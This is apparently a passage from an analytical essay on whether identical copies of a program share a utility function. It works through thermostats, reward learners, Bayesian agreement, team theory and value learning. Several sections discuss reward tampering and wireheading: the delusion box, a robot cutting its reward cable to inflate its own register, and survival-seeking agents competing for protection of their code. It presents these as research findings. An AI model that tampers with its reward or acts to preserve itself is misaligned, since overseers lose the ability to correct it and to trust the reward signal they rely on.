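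There is experimental evidence that the same goal can produce peace or conflict depending on how plentiful resources are. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a game called Gathering, in which two players collect apples on a grid. A player gets one point for each apple, and apples grow back after a fixed time. The players can also fire a beam at each other, and a player hit twice drops out of the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to reduce competition for apples. The two players used the same learning method, but each trained its own network.

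After 40 million steps of training, players fired often if they had trained where apples grew back slowly or where a hit removed a rival for a long time. They fired less if apples were plentiful or removals were short. In every version, players earned points for their own apples, so the difference in aggression came from the environment. Attacking a twin therefore does not by itself show that an agent wants to be ahead of it.

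Attacks like these are evidence against the players trying to maximise *a* + *b*. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) reports that aggression wastes time and reduces total welfare in a version of Gathering where language models write the players' policies. A player that attacks can therefore gain apples for itself while reducing the total the two collect.

Scarcity does not make every program aggressive, though. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulated world in which agents run by language models needed energy and could share it or attack one another. In an experiment that capped the population at 60, only agents run by GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash attacked others. Those run by GPT-4.1-mini stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce. We can't tell from this whether they were unwilling to fight over energy or had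 enough of it.

### A mirror-symmetric room

In the rooms so far, A and B might differ because they see different things. We can rule this out by making the room symmetric about a line across the middle of the table. Every unit of ore on A's side has a counterpart on B's side. B's body is a mirror image of A's, and its camera scans from right to left while A's scans from left to right, so both copies receive the same string of numbers. The program uses no random numbers, and nothing in the physics of the room favours one side.

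At the first step the copies have the same code, memory and input, so they issue the same command. Their arms make mirror-image movements, which leaves the room symmetric. They therefore receive the same input at the second step and issue the same command again. The same holds at every later step, so the copies act alike as long as nothing outside the room affects it.

Neither copy can get ahead. If there were an eleventh unit exactly in the middle of the table, both would reach for it at the same moment, and neither could get it alone. They also couldn't agree to give it to one of them, because B would send every message that A sent. The same problem arises in rings of identical processors, where no deterministic program is guaranteed to pick one as leader.

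In this room *a* and *b* are equal at every moment, so an observer who recorded only the holdings could not tell which of the two either copy was trying to increase. But making A idle changes the result from (5, 5) to (0, 10), and making B idle changes it to (10, 0). The copies therefore increase different quantities, even though they receive identical inputs and always act alike.

The difference appears before any input has changed, so it doesn't depend on the idle copy breaking the symmetry and giving the other copy inputs it would never otherwise have received. Suppose each copy normally moves one unit at the first step, and we hold A's arm still for that step only. B has received the same input as before and issues the same command, so the state becomes (0, 1) instead of (1, 1). A's command would have put a unit on A's tray and had no effect on B's.

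Identical code and identical inputs therefore do not guarantee identical utility functions. From its own point of view, each copy has the same goal, to get ore for itself. But the copies are wired differently, so A's arm fills one tray and B's arm fills the other.

Skalse's claim is about the two agents separately. We would get a different answer for the program as a whole. Idling both copies leaves both trays empty, so together the copies raise *a* and *b* equally.

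### "Me" and the wallet

In the comments on Skalse's post, Robert Miles explained how self-reference could give the copies different goals. Both might contain the instruction to maximise the resources that "I" control, which refers to A's resources in A and B's in B. Miles concluded that the part of the code we might call a utility function does not yet map states of the world to numbers, because "I" is undefined until we specify the agent.

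For example, the instruction alone doesn't determine the value of the state (7, 3), which is 7 if "me" is A and 3 if "me" is B. It would if we made the agent's position a further input, but Skalse's utility functions take only the state of the world. So on Miles's account, the copies shared an expression that yields a utility function once "me" refers to a particular agent, but they never shared a utility function.

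Vaniver described this in terms of pointers. Alice and Bob are clones, but each one's goal points to their own wallet. Alice optimises for the dollars in hers and Bob for the dollars in his, so they end up fighting over dollars.

Suppose instead that the program's instruction is to fill the tray with serial number 7, which is A's. Both copies will now carry ore to A's tray. At a table with ten units, the result is (10, 0) whether both copies work or only one does. If there is plenty of ore and little time, each copy's work raises *a*, and neither has any reason to obstruct the other. The copies still have identical source code, but they no longer conflict because "tray number 7" refers to the same tray for both of them.

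Vaniver accepted that Alice and Bob have exactly the same source code. But he could not see how to create this sort of conflict without pointers that resolve differently for different copies, so he doubted how far the argument could be extended. If he is right, Skalse's example applies only to agents with indexical goals, though Skalse needs just one sound example.

Pointers of this sort are also hard to avoid. Someone who writes a program before knowing where its copies will run cannot give each copy the serial number of its tray, and will probably write something like "the tray in front of the camera". Even a serial number can fail to identify a single tray. If someone duplicated the entire room, two trays would be numbered 7, and a copy in each room would fill the nearer one.

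Even a colour can serve as such a pointer. In Leibo and colleagues' Gathering, each player appears blue in its own view and red in its opponent's. A rule such as "collect apples for the blue player" would therefore make each copy favour itself, although the rule doesn't mention the agent following it. Chris van Merwijk went further in the comments on Skalse's post, arguing that a difference in location is enough, without any explicit self-reference.

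## Two identical controllers connected to different sensors

In his comment on Skalse's post, van Merwijk said that two identical worms in different places will have different utility functions because their atoms are not in exactly the same location. He thought this was probably true of almost all possible agents. In his view, two copies would share a utility function only if they contained "a very complex and specific ontological model", a particular kind of picture of what the world consists of.

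A difference in location alone doesn't give two agents different utility functions. Two paperclip makers in different places both push towards more paperclips. A worm, however, responds to conditions at its own skin. Suppose two worms each burrow until their skin is moist, and the only damp patch has room for one. If either worm stops burrowing, the other gets the patch, so they push towards different states. But if the soil is damp everywhere, we could say that both worms push towards a world in which worms are moist, and that each works on the only worm it can move. This is probably what philh meant when he replied that such agents have the same utility function and merely take different actions.

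### Two thermostats in one room

Suppose two copies of a controller are in the same room. Their whole program is to heat when the sensor reads below 20 degrees and cool when it reads above 20. One copy's sensor is by a draughty window and reads 17, while the other's is by a stove and reads 23. The first copy therefore heats while the second cools.

Let *W* be the temperature at the window and *S* the temperature at the stove. The controllers then push towards higher values of these two functions:

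*u*(window controller) = −(*W* − 20)²

*u*(stove controller) = −(*S* − 20)²

Each function reaches its maximum, zero, when the temperature in question is exactly 20. The functions use squares only for convenience. The negative of the distance from 20 would fit just as well, because a program that can only heat and cool never has to choose between gambles.

To apply the idling test, we need to know what the controllers' actions do. In this toy model, each controller can warm or cool the whole room evenly by one degree an hour, and the draught and the stove keep the window six degrees colder than the stove. After an hour, the results are:

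| | *W* | *S* | −(*W* − 20)² | −(*S* − 20)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both controllers work | 17 | 23 | −9 | −9 |
| Window controller is idle | 16 | 22 | −16 | −4 |
| Stove controller is idle | 18 | 24 | −4 | −16 |

Each controller raises its own function and lowers the other's. However, the sum of the two functions is −18 when both work and −20 when either is idle, so on this evening both controllers also help reduce the total deviation from 20.

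If a colder evening starts with 16 degrees at the window and 22 at the stove, the controllers again cancel each other out and the temperatures stay at (16, 22). If the stove controller were idle, the temperatures would rise to (17, 23). The stove controller therefore produces (16, 22) instead of (17, 23), whereas on the first evening the window controller produced (17, 23) instead of (16, 22). If both controllers were increasing the same function of the two temperatures, that function would have to be higher at each of these states than at the other. This is impossible, so they have no common function of that kind.

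philh's description would fit better if a wall divided the room and each controller could affect only its own side. Idling either controller would then leave one side further from 20 and the other side unchanged, so both would push towards a smaller total deviation. But someone could knock a hole in the wall, and the same two controllers would start to work against each other. As with the plentiful ore, the absence of conflict tells us about the surroundings and not about a shared goal.

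The thermostats also bear on Vaniver's doubt that copies could come into conflict without pointers. The program contains no word for the controller that runs it, but it contains the word "reading", which refers to the temperature at the window in one copy and the temperature at the stove in the other. In Vaniver's terms that is a pointer, so he and van Merwijk can both be right. Almost any program that receives input contains such a pointer, though two copies will differ only if it refers to different things in each.

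We can prevent this difference without giving the controllers a complex model of the world. Suppose we run a cable between them and add a line of code that makes each act on the average of the two readings. Both controllers now calculate an average of 20 and switch off, and both will heat if the average later falls. They have a common function, −((*W* + *S*)/2 − 20)². The cable is essential, because if we instead connected each controller to a sensor in a different neighbouring room, the same code would make them control different averages. Van Merwijk is therefore right that the code alone doesn't guarantee a common function, but he exaggerates how hard it is to arrange one. His "almost all" is also difficult to assess, because he doesn't say how to count possible agents.

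### Crossed wires

The two thermostats read different temperatures, but both acted on the whole room. To see what difference the output side of the wiring makes, imagine a bed whose two sides have separate heating and cooling, with one copy of a controller for each. These controllers are slightly more refined than the thermostats, because they heat or cool at a rate proportional to the deviation they read. Let *x* be the deviation of the left side from its target temperature, *y* the deviation of the right side, and *k* a positive number that measures how strongly the controllers respond. With the correct wiring,

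d*x*/d*t* = −*kx* and d*y*/d*t* = −*ky*.

Both deviations shrink exponentially. If *k* is 0.1 per minute and the left side starts one degree too warm, it is 0.37 degrees too warm after ten minutes and 0.05 after thirty.

Now suppose that someone plugs in the cables the wrong way round, so that each controller reads one side of the bed and heats or cools the other. The equations become

d*x*/d*t* = −*ky* and d*y*/d*t* = −*kx*.

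Adding and subtracting them gives

d(*x* + *y*)/d*t* = −*k*(*x* + *y*) and d(*x* − *y*)/d*t* = *k*(*x* − *y*).

The sum of the deviations shrinks exponentially, while the difference between them grows exponentially. When the left side is too warm, the controller that reads it cools the right side. The right side becomes too cold, so the other controller heats the left, and so on:

| Minutes | Left side, *x* | Right side, *y* | Sum | Difference |
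|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | −1.2 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 3.8 | −3.6 | 0.14 | 7.4 |
| 30 | 10.1 | −10.0 | 0.05 | 20.1 |

The bed would reach its target only if the two sides started with exactly the same deviation. A difference of a thousandth of a degree would grow to a whole degree in about 69 minutes. In a real bed, the power of the heaters would eventually limit the growth, and heat would leak into the room. If the room is at the target temperature and each side loses its deviation at a rate *m*, the difference still grows whenever *k* is larger than *m*. Reversing the rule in both copies, so that each controller heats when its reading is warm, would not help, because the difference would shrink but the sum of the deviations would grow.

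The controllers in the crossed bed share an undesirable function, −*xy*, which is positive when one side is too warm and the other too cold, and grows as their temperatures move apart. The controller that reads the left side raises −*xy* at a rate of *kx*², and its twin raises it at a rate of *ky*², neither of which is ever negative. In the correctly wired bed, both controllers raise −(*x*² + *y*²) in the same way. So the two copies in either bed can share a function, but copies in different beds do not. All four run the same code, but what they optimise also depends on the wiring.

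We can reasonably say that the crossed controllers are still trying to hold the bed at its target, and failing, if we include the people who made them. For Kenton and colleagues, a thermostat is an agent only together with its designers, whose goal stays the same when someone mixes up the cables. But that goal isn't in the source code, which works equally well with either arrangement of cables. Someone who wanted the cables crossed could use the same software.

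### Richer agents

Thermostats are so simple inside that what they are connected to could matter unusually much. In *True Believers*, Dennett considered what happens as we make them more sophisticated. A thermostat has no concept of a room or of cold, even if we might say it believes the room is too cold. The same mechanism could regulate the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other devices. Dennett says its belief is about a particular boiler only because it is fastened to that boiler.

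He then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. The more we add, the fewer environments it will work in, and the more likely it is to detect that we have moved it. A program that buys boiler fuel and looks for shivering people can't easily control a train. This suggests that a sophisticated agent's code determines much more about its goal than a thermostat's code does.

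According to Dennett, even a sophisticated agent's internal workings don't fully determine what its beliefs are about. If someone secretly exchanged you for your replica on a planet that differed from Earth only in ways you couldn't detect, you would never know. Yet before the exchange, your beliefs about the boiler were about the one in your cellar, and your replica's were about a different one. To fully interpret a person's beliefs, we need to know where the person is, just as we do with a thermostat. Two copies of a very sophisticated heating program could therefore agree about everything that makes a house comfortable while heating different houses.

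Strictly speaking, even a correctly wired thermostat controls the temperature of its sensor, not of the room. In an exercise from *without models*, a discussion of control systems, someone holds a candle near a thermostat, and the room gets colder while the thermostat's temperature stays constant. So the window controller's function is about the temperature of its sensor, and the window matters only because the sensor is usually as cold as the window.

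### Agents that maximise reward

Programs that learn from rewards may have a similar relationship to the things their designers care about. Linda Linsefors, another commenter on Skalse's post, called reward learners an even simpler example than his. She said that each copy will optimise its own reward signal, and that the two signals are physically distinct. For example, two robots could run the same program, each with its own register, a small piece of memory where its rewards arrive as numbers. The program maximises "reward", but each copy increases the numbers in its own register.

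The utility function in such a program is defined over percepts, the inputs an agent receives, instead of states of the world. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, explains why this might appeal to a designer. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and it then adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are not fundamental. It is no longer clear what its goal requires, but the set of percepts it might receive stays the same, whatever it comes to believe about the world.

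The best-known design of this kind is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and acts to maximise its expected reward. De Blanc is dissatisfied with this approach because designers care about what an agent does to its environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

A function of percepts also says nothing about where the percepts come from. Let *u* be the function in the source code, and let *h*₁(*s*) and *h*₂(*s*) be the histories of percepts that the first and second copies have received if the world is in state *s*, where a state includes its past. The copies' utility functions, in Skalse's sense, are then

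*U*₁(*s*) = *u*(*h*₁(*s*)) and *U*₂(*s*) = *u*(*h*₂(*s*)).

The copies share *u*, but their different wiring gives them different histories. If *u* is the sum of rewards received, then in a state where the first robot has received 7 points and the second has received 3, *U*₁ is 7 and *U*₂ is 3. The same is true of the thermostats, where *u* is −(reading − 20)².

If a single cable delivered the same rewards to both registers, *U*₁ and *U*₂ would be equal in every state where the cable was intact. As long as neither robot could tamper with the cable, they would have every reason to work together. But the functions would still differ in states where someone had cut the cable, and a robot that could cut it and write large numbers into its own register would have a motive to do so.

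Crossed wires affect these robots differently from the bed controllers. If we connected each robot's program to the other robot's motors, *U*₁ and *U*₂ would not change, because the same rewards would still arrive in the same registers. A program that learned the effects of its actions could discover that it was moving the other body and plan accordingly. The utility function of an agent that learns and maximises is determined by its input wiring, and changing the output wiring affects only how the agent can pursue that function. The bed controllers could not learn, so their function changed along with their outputs.

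AIXI can maximise only a reward signal, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended it to a broad class of utility functions on whole histories of actions and percepts. This allows many more goals, but the wiring is still needed to turn these utility functions into functions of world states. Some of the agent's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history. One interpretation is that the agent might die, so the utility function must assign a value to histories that stop. If one of two identical copies died, its utility would then depend on its own history having stopped, even if the other copy carried on. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this interpretation, and they also consider treating the missing predictions as ignorance.

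### The delusion box

An agent whose utility depends on its percepts can get high utility by changing the percepts. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this possibility with an imaginary device they call the *delusion box*. The box sits between the environment and the agent's sensors, and the agent can program it to replace any observation with another. At first it lets everything through unchanged. They considered four types of agent, all modelled on AIXI:

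| Type of agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its latest observation | Sets the reward to its maximum, and can leave its other observations alone |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, as judged from its observations, preferably soon | Shows itself observations in which it has reached the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Makes its observations predictable |
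| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Avoids using the box constantly |

The knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently because it learns most from observations it does not expect. It can't learn much about the outside world from observations it wrote itself.

For the reinforcement-learning agent, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent expects an average reward of *r* without the box, and it gives the box a probability *P* of existing. Using the box is worth more than *P*, since the box would give it a reward of 1. Ignoring the box is worth less than *P* · *r* + (1 − *P*), even if we assume that the agent would get the maximum reward in every environment without a box. It will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

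*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

If *r* is one half, the agent never needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau call their conclusions "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to become as confident as the argument requires.

Giving each of our two robots a delusion box may not remove the conflict between them, even though each could write the maximum reward into its own register and leave the other alone. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, where the only alternative to the agent's program is a trivial one that always does the same thing, they argued that an optimal reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box acts exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The survival agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its code matches the original,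 and 0 otherwise.

Two copies of the survival agent can have conflicting goals even though they have the same original code, because each gets utility from the code in its own location. If the environment overwrote the first copy's program but not the second's, the first copy's utility would be 0 even though the original code still existed in the second. If only one program could be protected, the copies would compete for that protection.

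Sending both robots a reward whenever something good happens in the world, such as the room becoming tidy, may not give them a common goal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, point out that an agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied us, and that no observation can refute this. If both robots conclude that the goal is a tidy room, they have a common goal, but if both conclude that the goal is for reward to arrive, each has reason to secure its own reward, even though both have drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence.

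### Utility computed on a model of the world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed an alternative to utility functions that depend only on observations. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then calculates utility from the state of the world according to that model. Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs. They are out of sight as he writes, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from his picture of the situation. He would not want a delusion that kept him from knowing how they really were.

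In his formula, *q* is the model the agent has learned, *h* is its history, and *z* is one way the hidden states of the world might have developed:

*u*(*h*) = sum over all *z* of *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) · *u*(*h*, *z*), with *u*(*h*, *z*) defined in terms of the model *q*.

One of his examples has three hidden true-or-false variables that usually go through a fixed cycle. At each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the opposite of its value in the cycle. The agent can observe two of the variables and gets a utility of 1 when its action matches the third. It can also overwrite its own observations, but that would make its estimate of the third variable worse, and with no information its expected utility would be one half. It can do better by keeping its sensors working, so it doesn't delude itself.

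Hibbard acknowledges that he has shown this by example but not proved it for a broad class of agents. The argument also depends on the world being partly unpredictable, since an agent with a perfect model of a deterministic world would no longer need to observe it. And because the designer doesn't know in advance what the learned model will look like, the utility function has to start with a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent later tries to match to something in its model, possibly without success.

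A specification like that could give two copies the same utility function despite their different sensors. One robot might see John Smith through a camera while the other only reads his medical records, but if both identify the right man, they optimise for the same states of the world. Such a specification is probably close to the "specific ontological model" that van Merwijk said these agents would need.

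However, building a model isn't enough to guarantee that both copies have the same target, because a specification can be indexical. In Hibbard's example, the target is the variable that the agent does not observe. If a second copy had sensors for a different pair of variables, the same specification would select a different target. Hibbard also suggests that people learn models of the world and then attach their motives to things in them. His example is "our mothers", which most of us would match to different women.

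Two copies may also learn to represent the world differently. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats the delusion box as tampering with the inputs of a reward function, and adopts Hibbard's idea of making the reward depend on the agent's beliefs as a possible solution. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. One predictive model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possible states as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would then encourage opposite behaviour. The paper raises this as a problem for a single agent whose model changes, but it would apply equally to two copies that learned their models separately.

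### Learning from reward without pursuing it

Linsefors's example assumes that a system that learns from reward will also pursue reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that this does not generally follow. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets plenty of reward and reliably prefers reward to completing its task when it can have only one. He doesn't expect training to produce agents that are primarily reward optimizers.

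His reason is that reward changes a system by strengthening the computations that led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that made the robot do so, which are probably about rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn what the button does, but pressing it would only make the robot more inclined to press it again, and its training has given it no reason to want that. Turner also objects to the argument that training must produce reward optimisers because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for the spread of genes but did not produce creatures whose goal is to spread them.

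Suppose we copy the trained robot and put both copies in one office. If they care about rubbish being in bins, idling either one leaves more rubbish on the floor, and they share a utility function even if each has its own button. But the trainer pressed the button only when the robot itself had put something in a bin, so training might equally have strengthened a goal like "rubbish that I put in a bin". Two copies with that goal would compete for the last piece of rubbish. Turner's argument is a reason to doubt that each copy pursues its own reward signal, but it is consistent with either of these other goals.

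In a note added in 2023, Turner says the essay is about training methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without using a model of the environment. He accepts that AIXI explicitly maximises reward, but he knows of no real training method whose results approach AIXI. Others think he underestimates how often reward is the target. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that gwern disagreed with him and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. For example, a training method that uses no model of the environment might produce a network that builds one and uses it to plan for reward. In Meinke's example, described earlier, the model had already learned to value reward.

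So we cannot tell from the training method alone whether Linsefors's point applies to a particular system. Turner's definition suggests testing this by letting the system choose between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without getting reward. With two copies, we could add the option of sending the reward to the twin. A copy that cared about reward wherever it arrived would value that option as much as getting the reward itself, whereas a copy that cared only about its own signal would not value it at all.

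## Two copies that receive different information or instructions

A thermostat's reading and a robot's reward help define each copy's goal. Many other inputs only give an agent information about the world. Two copies that receive different information of this kind can work against each other even though they want the same outcome.

### One truck and two mines

Suppose two copies of a program both want as many paperclips as possible to exist. They share a truck that has time for one trip, to either a north mine or a south mine. One mine holds enough iron for 100 paperclips and the other is empty, and each is equally likely to be the rich one. Each copy receives a signal that points to the rich mine 80% of the time, and the signals err independently. One copy, the "north copy", receives a signal pointing to the north mine, and the other, the "south copy", receives one pointing to the south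 mine.

By Bayes' theorem, the north copy's probability that the north mine is rich is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

It therefore expects 80 paperclips from a trip north and 20 from a trip south. The south copy expects the reverse:

| | Chance that the north mine is rich | Paperclips expected from the north | Paperclips expected from the south |
|---|---|---|---|
| North copy, with its own signal | 80% | 80 | 20 |
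| South copy, with its own signal | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| Either copy, with both signals | 50% | 50 | 50 |

The copies order the truck to different mines, so they push the world towards different states. Skalse inferred from a conflict like this that his copies optimised different utility functions, but that inference would fail here because a single function, the number of paperclips, explains both orders given what each copy believes. philh's reply about the worms, that they share a function and merely act differently, fits these copies better. By contrast, the copies in the mirror-symmetric room received the same inputs but had different targets.

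If the copies share their signals, the conflict ends. One signal makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of the north and the other makes them 4 to 1 against, so the two cancel out. Neither copy then has a reason to prefer either mine, and a rule in their shared program such as "if in doubt, go north" is enough to decide between them. By contrast, the copies that gathered ore for themselves could have kept competing even after sharing everything they knew.

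The idling test can mislead. Suppose the north mine is in fact the rich one, and the truck is equally likely to obey either of two conflicting orders. When both copies work, the average is 50 paperclips. If the north copy is idle, the truck brings back nothing, and if the south copy is idle, it brings back enough iron for 100. Applied to that day alone, the test would therefore count the south copy as working against paperclips.

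To avoid blaming a copy for bad luck, we have to average over the signals it might have received. Both signals are right with probability 0.64 and they disagree with probability 0.32, so the average with both copies working is

0.64 × 100 + 0.32 × 50 = 80.

The average is also 80 if either copy works alone, because a second signal of the same quality either confirms the first or makes the odds even, and so never makes the other mine the better choice. To see what a copy is trying to achieve, we should look at cases in which it knows something its twin does not. If only one copy receives a signal and its twin leaves the choice to it, stopping the informed copy from working lowers the average from 80 to 50, because the twin then has to guess. The drop is the same whichever copy receives the signal.

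### Why copies should agree about the facts

Sharing signals worked because the copies had the same *prior*, the probabilities an agent starts with before it receives any evidence. Aumann (1976) proved more generally, in *Agreeing to Disagree*, that if two people have the same prior, and their *posteriors* for an event (their probabilities after taking account of the evidence) are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if they rest on quite different evidence. Something is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

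In the proof, an agent's information divides the possible states of the world into cells. The agent knows which cell contains the actual state, but not which state that is. For example, the north copy has one cell for the states in which its signal names the north and another for those in which it names the south. To find what is common knowledge, we take both agents' cells and keep merging any that overlap. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* also describes this procedure. Let *M* be the merged group that contains the actual state. Something is common knowledge if it is true in every state in *M*.

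Now suppose it is common knowledge that the first agent gives an event *E* the probability *q*₁. Then in every one of that agent's cells within *M*,

*p*(*E* and the cell) = *q*₁ · *p*(the cell).

Adding these up over all the cells gives *p*(*E* and *M*) = *q*₁ · *p*(*M*). The same reasoning about the second agent gives *p*(*E* and *M*) = *q*₂ · *p*(*M*), so *q*₁ and *q*₂ are equal.

Before the truck copies communicate, each cell of one overlaps both cells of the other, so *M* contains every possible state. The north copy's probability is 80% in some of those states and 20% in others, so it is not common knowledge, and the theorem allows the copies to disagree. But the copies can also communicate through their orders to the truck. If the north copy sees the order to go south and knows that a copy with the same program and goal sent it, it can work out what signal the other copy received.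 The conflict should therefore last only while the copies are unaware of each other's orders or don't know who sent them.

Two agents can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In Aumann's counterexample, someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Ann learns whether the card is one of the first two or one of the last two, and Bob learns only whether it is card 4. Suppose it is card 1. Ann then says the probability that the card is 1 or 4 is one half, and Bob says it is one third. Ann knows Bob's answer because she knows that the card isn't 4, and Bob knows Ann's because she would say one half whatever the card was. But Bob thinks it might be card 3, in which case Ann would not know whether his answer was one third or one. His answer is therefore not common knowledge, and they can continue to disagree.

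The assumption of a common prior is controversial when applied to people. According to Aumann, John Harsanyi held that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Aumann grants that his own theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. He doesn't think this is conclusive, because each may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning.

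The assumption of common priors is much easier to accept for copies of a program. In a passage from *Are Disagreements Honest?* quoted by Econlib, Cowen and Hanson explain common priors as meaning that people "would believe the same thing given the same information". Two copies of a deterministic program will compute the same probabilities if they receive exactly the same inputs. A copy also can't suspect its twin of a bias in the program without suspecting itself, although both may be biased in the same way. The program still has to revise its probabilities consistently, and both copies have to be considering the same event. For example, "the nearest mine is rich" may refer to different mines for different copies.

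A probability doesn't always convey the evidence behind it. In one of Aumann's examples, two people toss the same coin, starting with a uniform prior over its bias. One gets three heads in four tosses and the other gets one head in four, so their probabilities of heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. Neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, and a single toss that came up heads would also have led to 2/3. Aumann's result implies that they will keep exchanging revised probabilities until these are equal. The truck copies have an easier task because, with only two possibilities and independent signals, the odds contain everything relevant. It doesn't matter whether odds of 4 to 1 come from one signal or from two for the north and one for the south.

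Aumann assumes that people announcing their probabilities trust each other. The truck copies have good reason to be honest, since a lie could send the truck to the wrong mine and leave both copies with fewer paperclips. But a copy that wants ore for itself has a reason to tell its twin to look in the wrong place. Different goals can therefore keep the copies' beliefs from converging, even when identical code gives them a common prior.

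### Teams

Economists have studied groups like the truck copies since the 1950s. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) describes a particularly simple form of organisation, which Marschak called a team. Radner (2018), who developed the theory with Marschak, defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different variables and may have different information. He places team theory between the theory of individual decisions and game theory.

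In *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, Arrow (1982) worked out a case in which each manager knows the supply of only one resource. We can adapt it to our program by putting one copy in charge of iron and another in charge of coal. One unit of each makes a paperclip, and any unit a copy keeps back makes a quarter of a paperclip by another process. Each copy has between 0 and 100 units, with every amount equally likely, and neither can see the other's stock.

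Arrow showed that the best rule for every manager is to contribute everything up to a fixed ceiling and keep the rest. Raising the ceiling by a unit yields an extra paperclip if both stocks exceed it, and costs a quarter of a paperclip for each stock that exceeds it. The best ceiling *y* balances the two:

(1 − *y*/100)² = 2 × ¼ × (1 − *y*/100), which gives *y* = 50.

With this rule, the copies make 35.4 paperclips on average. If each could see the other's stock, both would contribute the smaller of the two amounts, and the average would be 41.7. A cable between them would therefore add at most about six paperclips on average.

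Suppose one copy has 70 units of iron and the other has 30 of coal. They contribute 50 and 30, which wastes 20 units of iron. The iron copy was following the best rule for the goal they share, but someone who saw the leftover iron might conclude that it cared more about its own contribution than about the number of paperclips. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* reports a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that finding the best rules is itself NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case. Poor coordination is therefore weak evidence that two copies have different goals.

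### Learning what to want

Other inputs affect what an agent is trying to achieve. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed *value learners*, agents that can learn and maximise a utility function they don't know at the start, as long as their designers specify what counts as evidence about it. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, such an agent has a probability distribution over utility functions and updates it on its history of observations and actions. To choose an action, it considers the histories that might follow and values each one using the distribution it would have after that history.

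Suppose two copies of a planning program must decide whether an empty site should become a park or a car park, and both have the goal of doing what most residents want. They know that residents are split 60 to 40 but not which way. Each copy interviews residents at random. Every answer in favour of a park multiplies the odds that most people want one by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every answer in favour of a car park divides them by 1.5. After four interviews, one copy may have heard three people ask for a park and one for a car park, which makes a majority for the park 69% likely. The other copy may have heard the reverse, which makes it 31% likely. But if most people do want a park, a copy that interviews a hundred residents will typically hear 60 ask for a park and 40 for a car park. The odds are then 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, and both copies will almost certainly recommend the park.

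Now suppose one copy is told to serve Ann, who wants a park on the site, and the other is told to serve Bob, who wants a car park. At first neither copy knows what its user wants, so they have no reason to disagree about the site. As they learn more, their recommendations diverge, and sharing their evidence doesn't resolve the disagreement. Even if both copies know exactly what Ann and Bob want and agree about every other fact, they will still recommend different plans.

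Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives a formula that shows how the two cases differ. The agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

sum over *w* of *P*(*w* | *e*, *a*) · *V*(*w*), where *V*(*w*) = sum over *u* of *u*(*w*) · *P*(*C*(*u*) | *w*).

Here *w* is a possible world, *e* is the evidence so far, and *C*(*u*) is the claim that *u* is the correct utility function. The function *V* assigns a number to each world, as Skalse's definition requires. When the agent learns something, *V* stays the same and only the probabilities of the worlds change.

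The copies that study the town therefore have the same utility function, *V*, even though they recommend different plans. Their "values" differ only in that they have different beliefs about what the town wants, much as the truck copies have different beliefs about the mines. For the copies that serve Ann and Bob, "correct" means "what my user wants", so each copy has a different *V*.

Dewey's value learners weight utility functions by the agent's own history instead of by the world. Armstrong criticises this because it doesn't distinguish between worlds that look the same to the agent. This choice may make little difference if the history is treated as evidence about a fact, such as what a town wants. But if telling a copy that a plan is right makes it right for that copy, then what each copy is told determines its target, and two copies can have different targets without either being mistaken.

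More evidence also can't make copies agree on what to value if they avoid gathering it. In Armstrong's example, an agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, thinks each is equally likely to be the right thing to value, and can ask which it is. If it mistakenly judges its later actions by its current mix of values, asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. With the formula above, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

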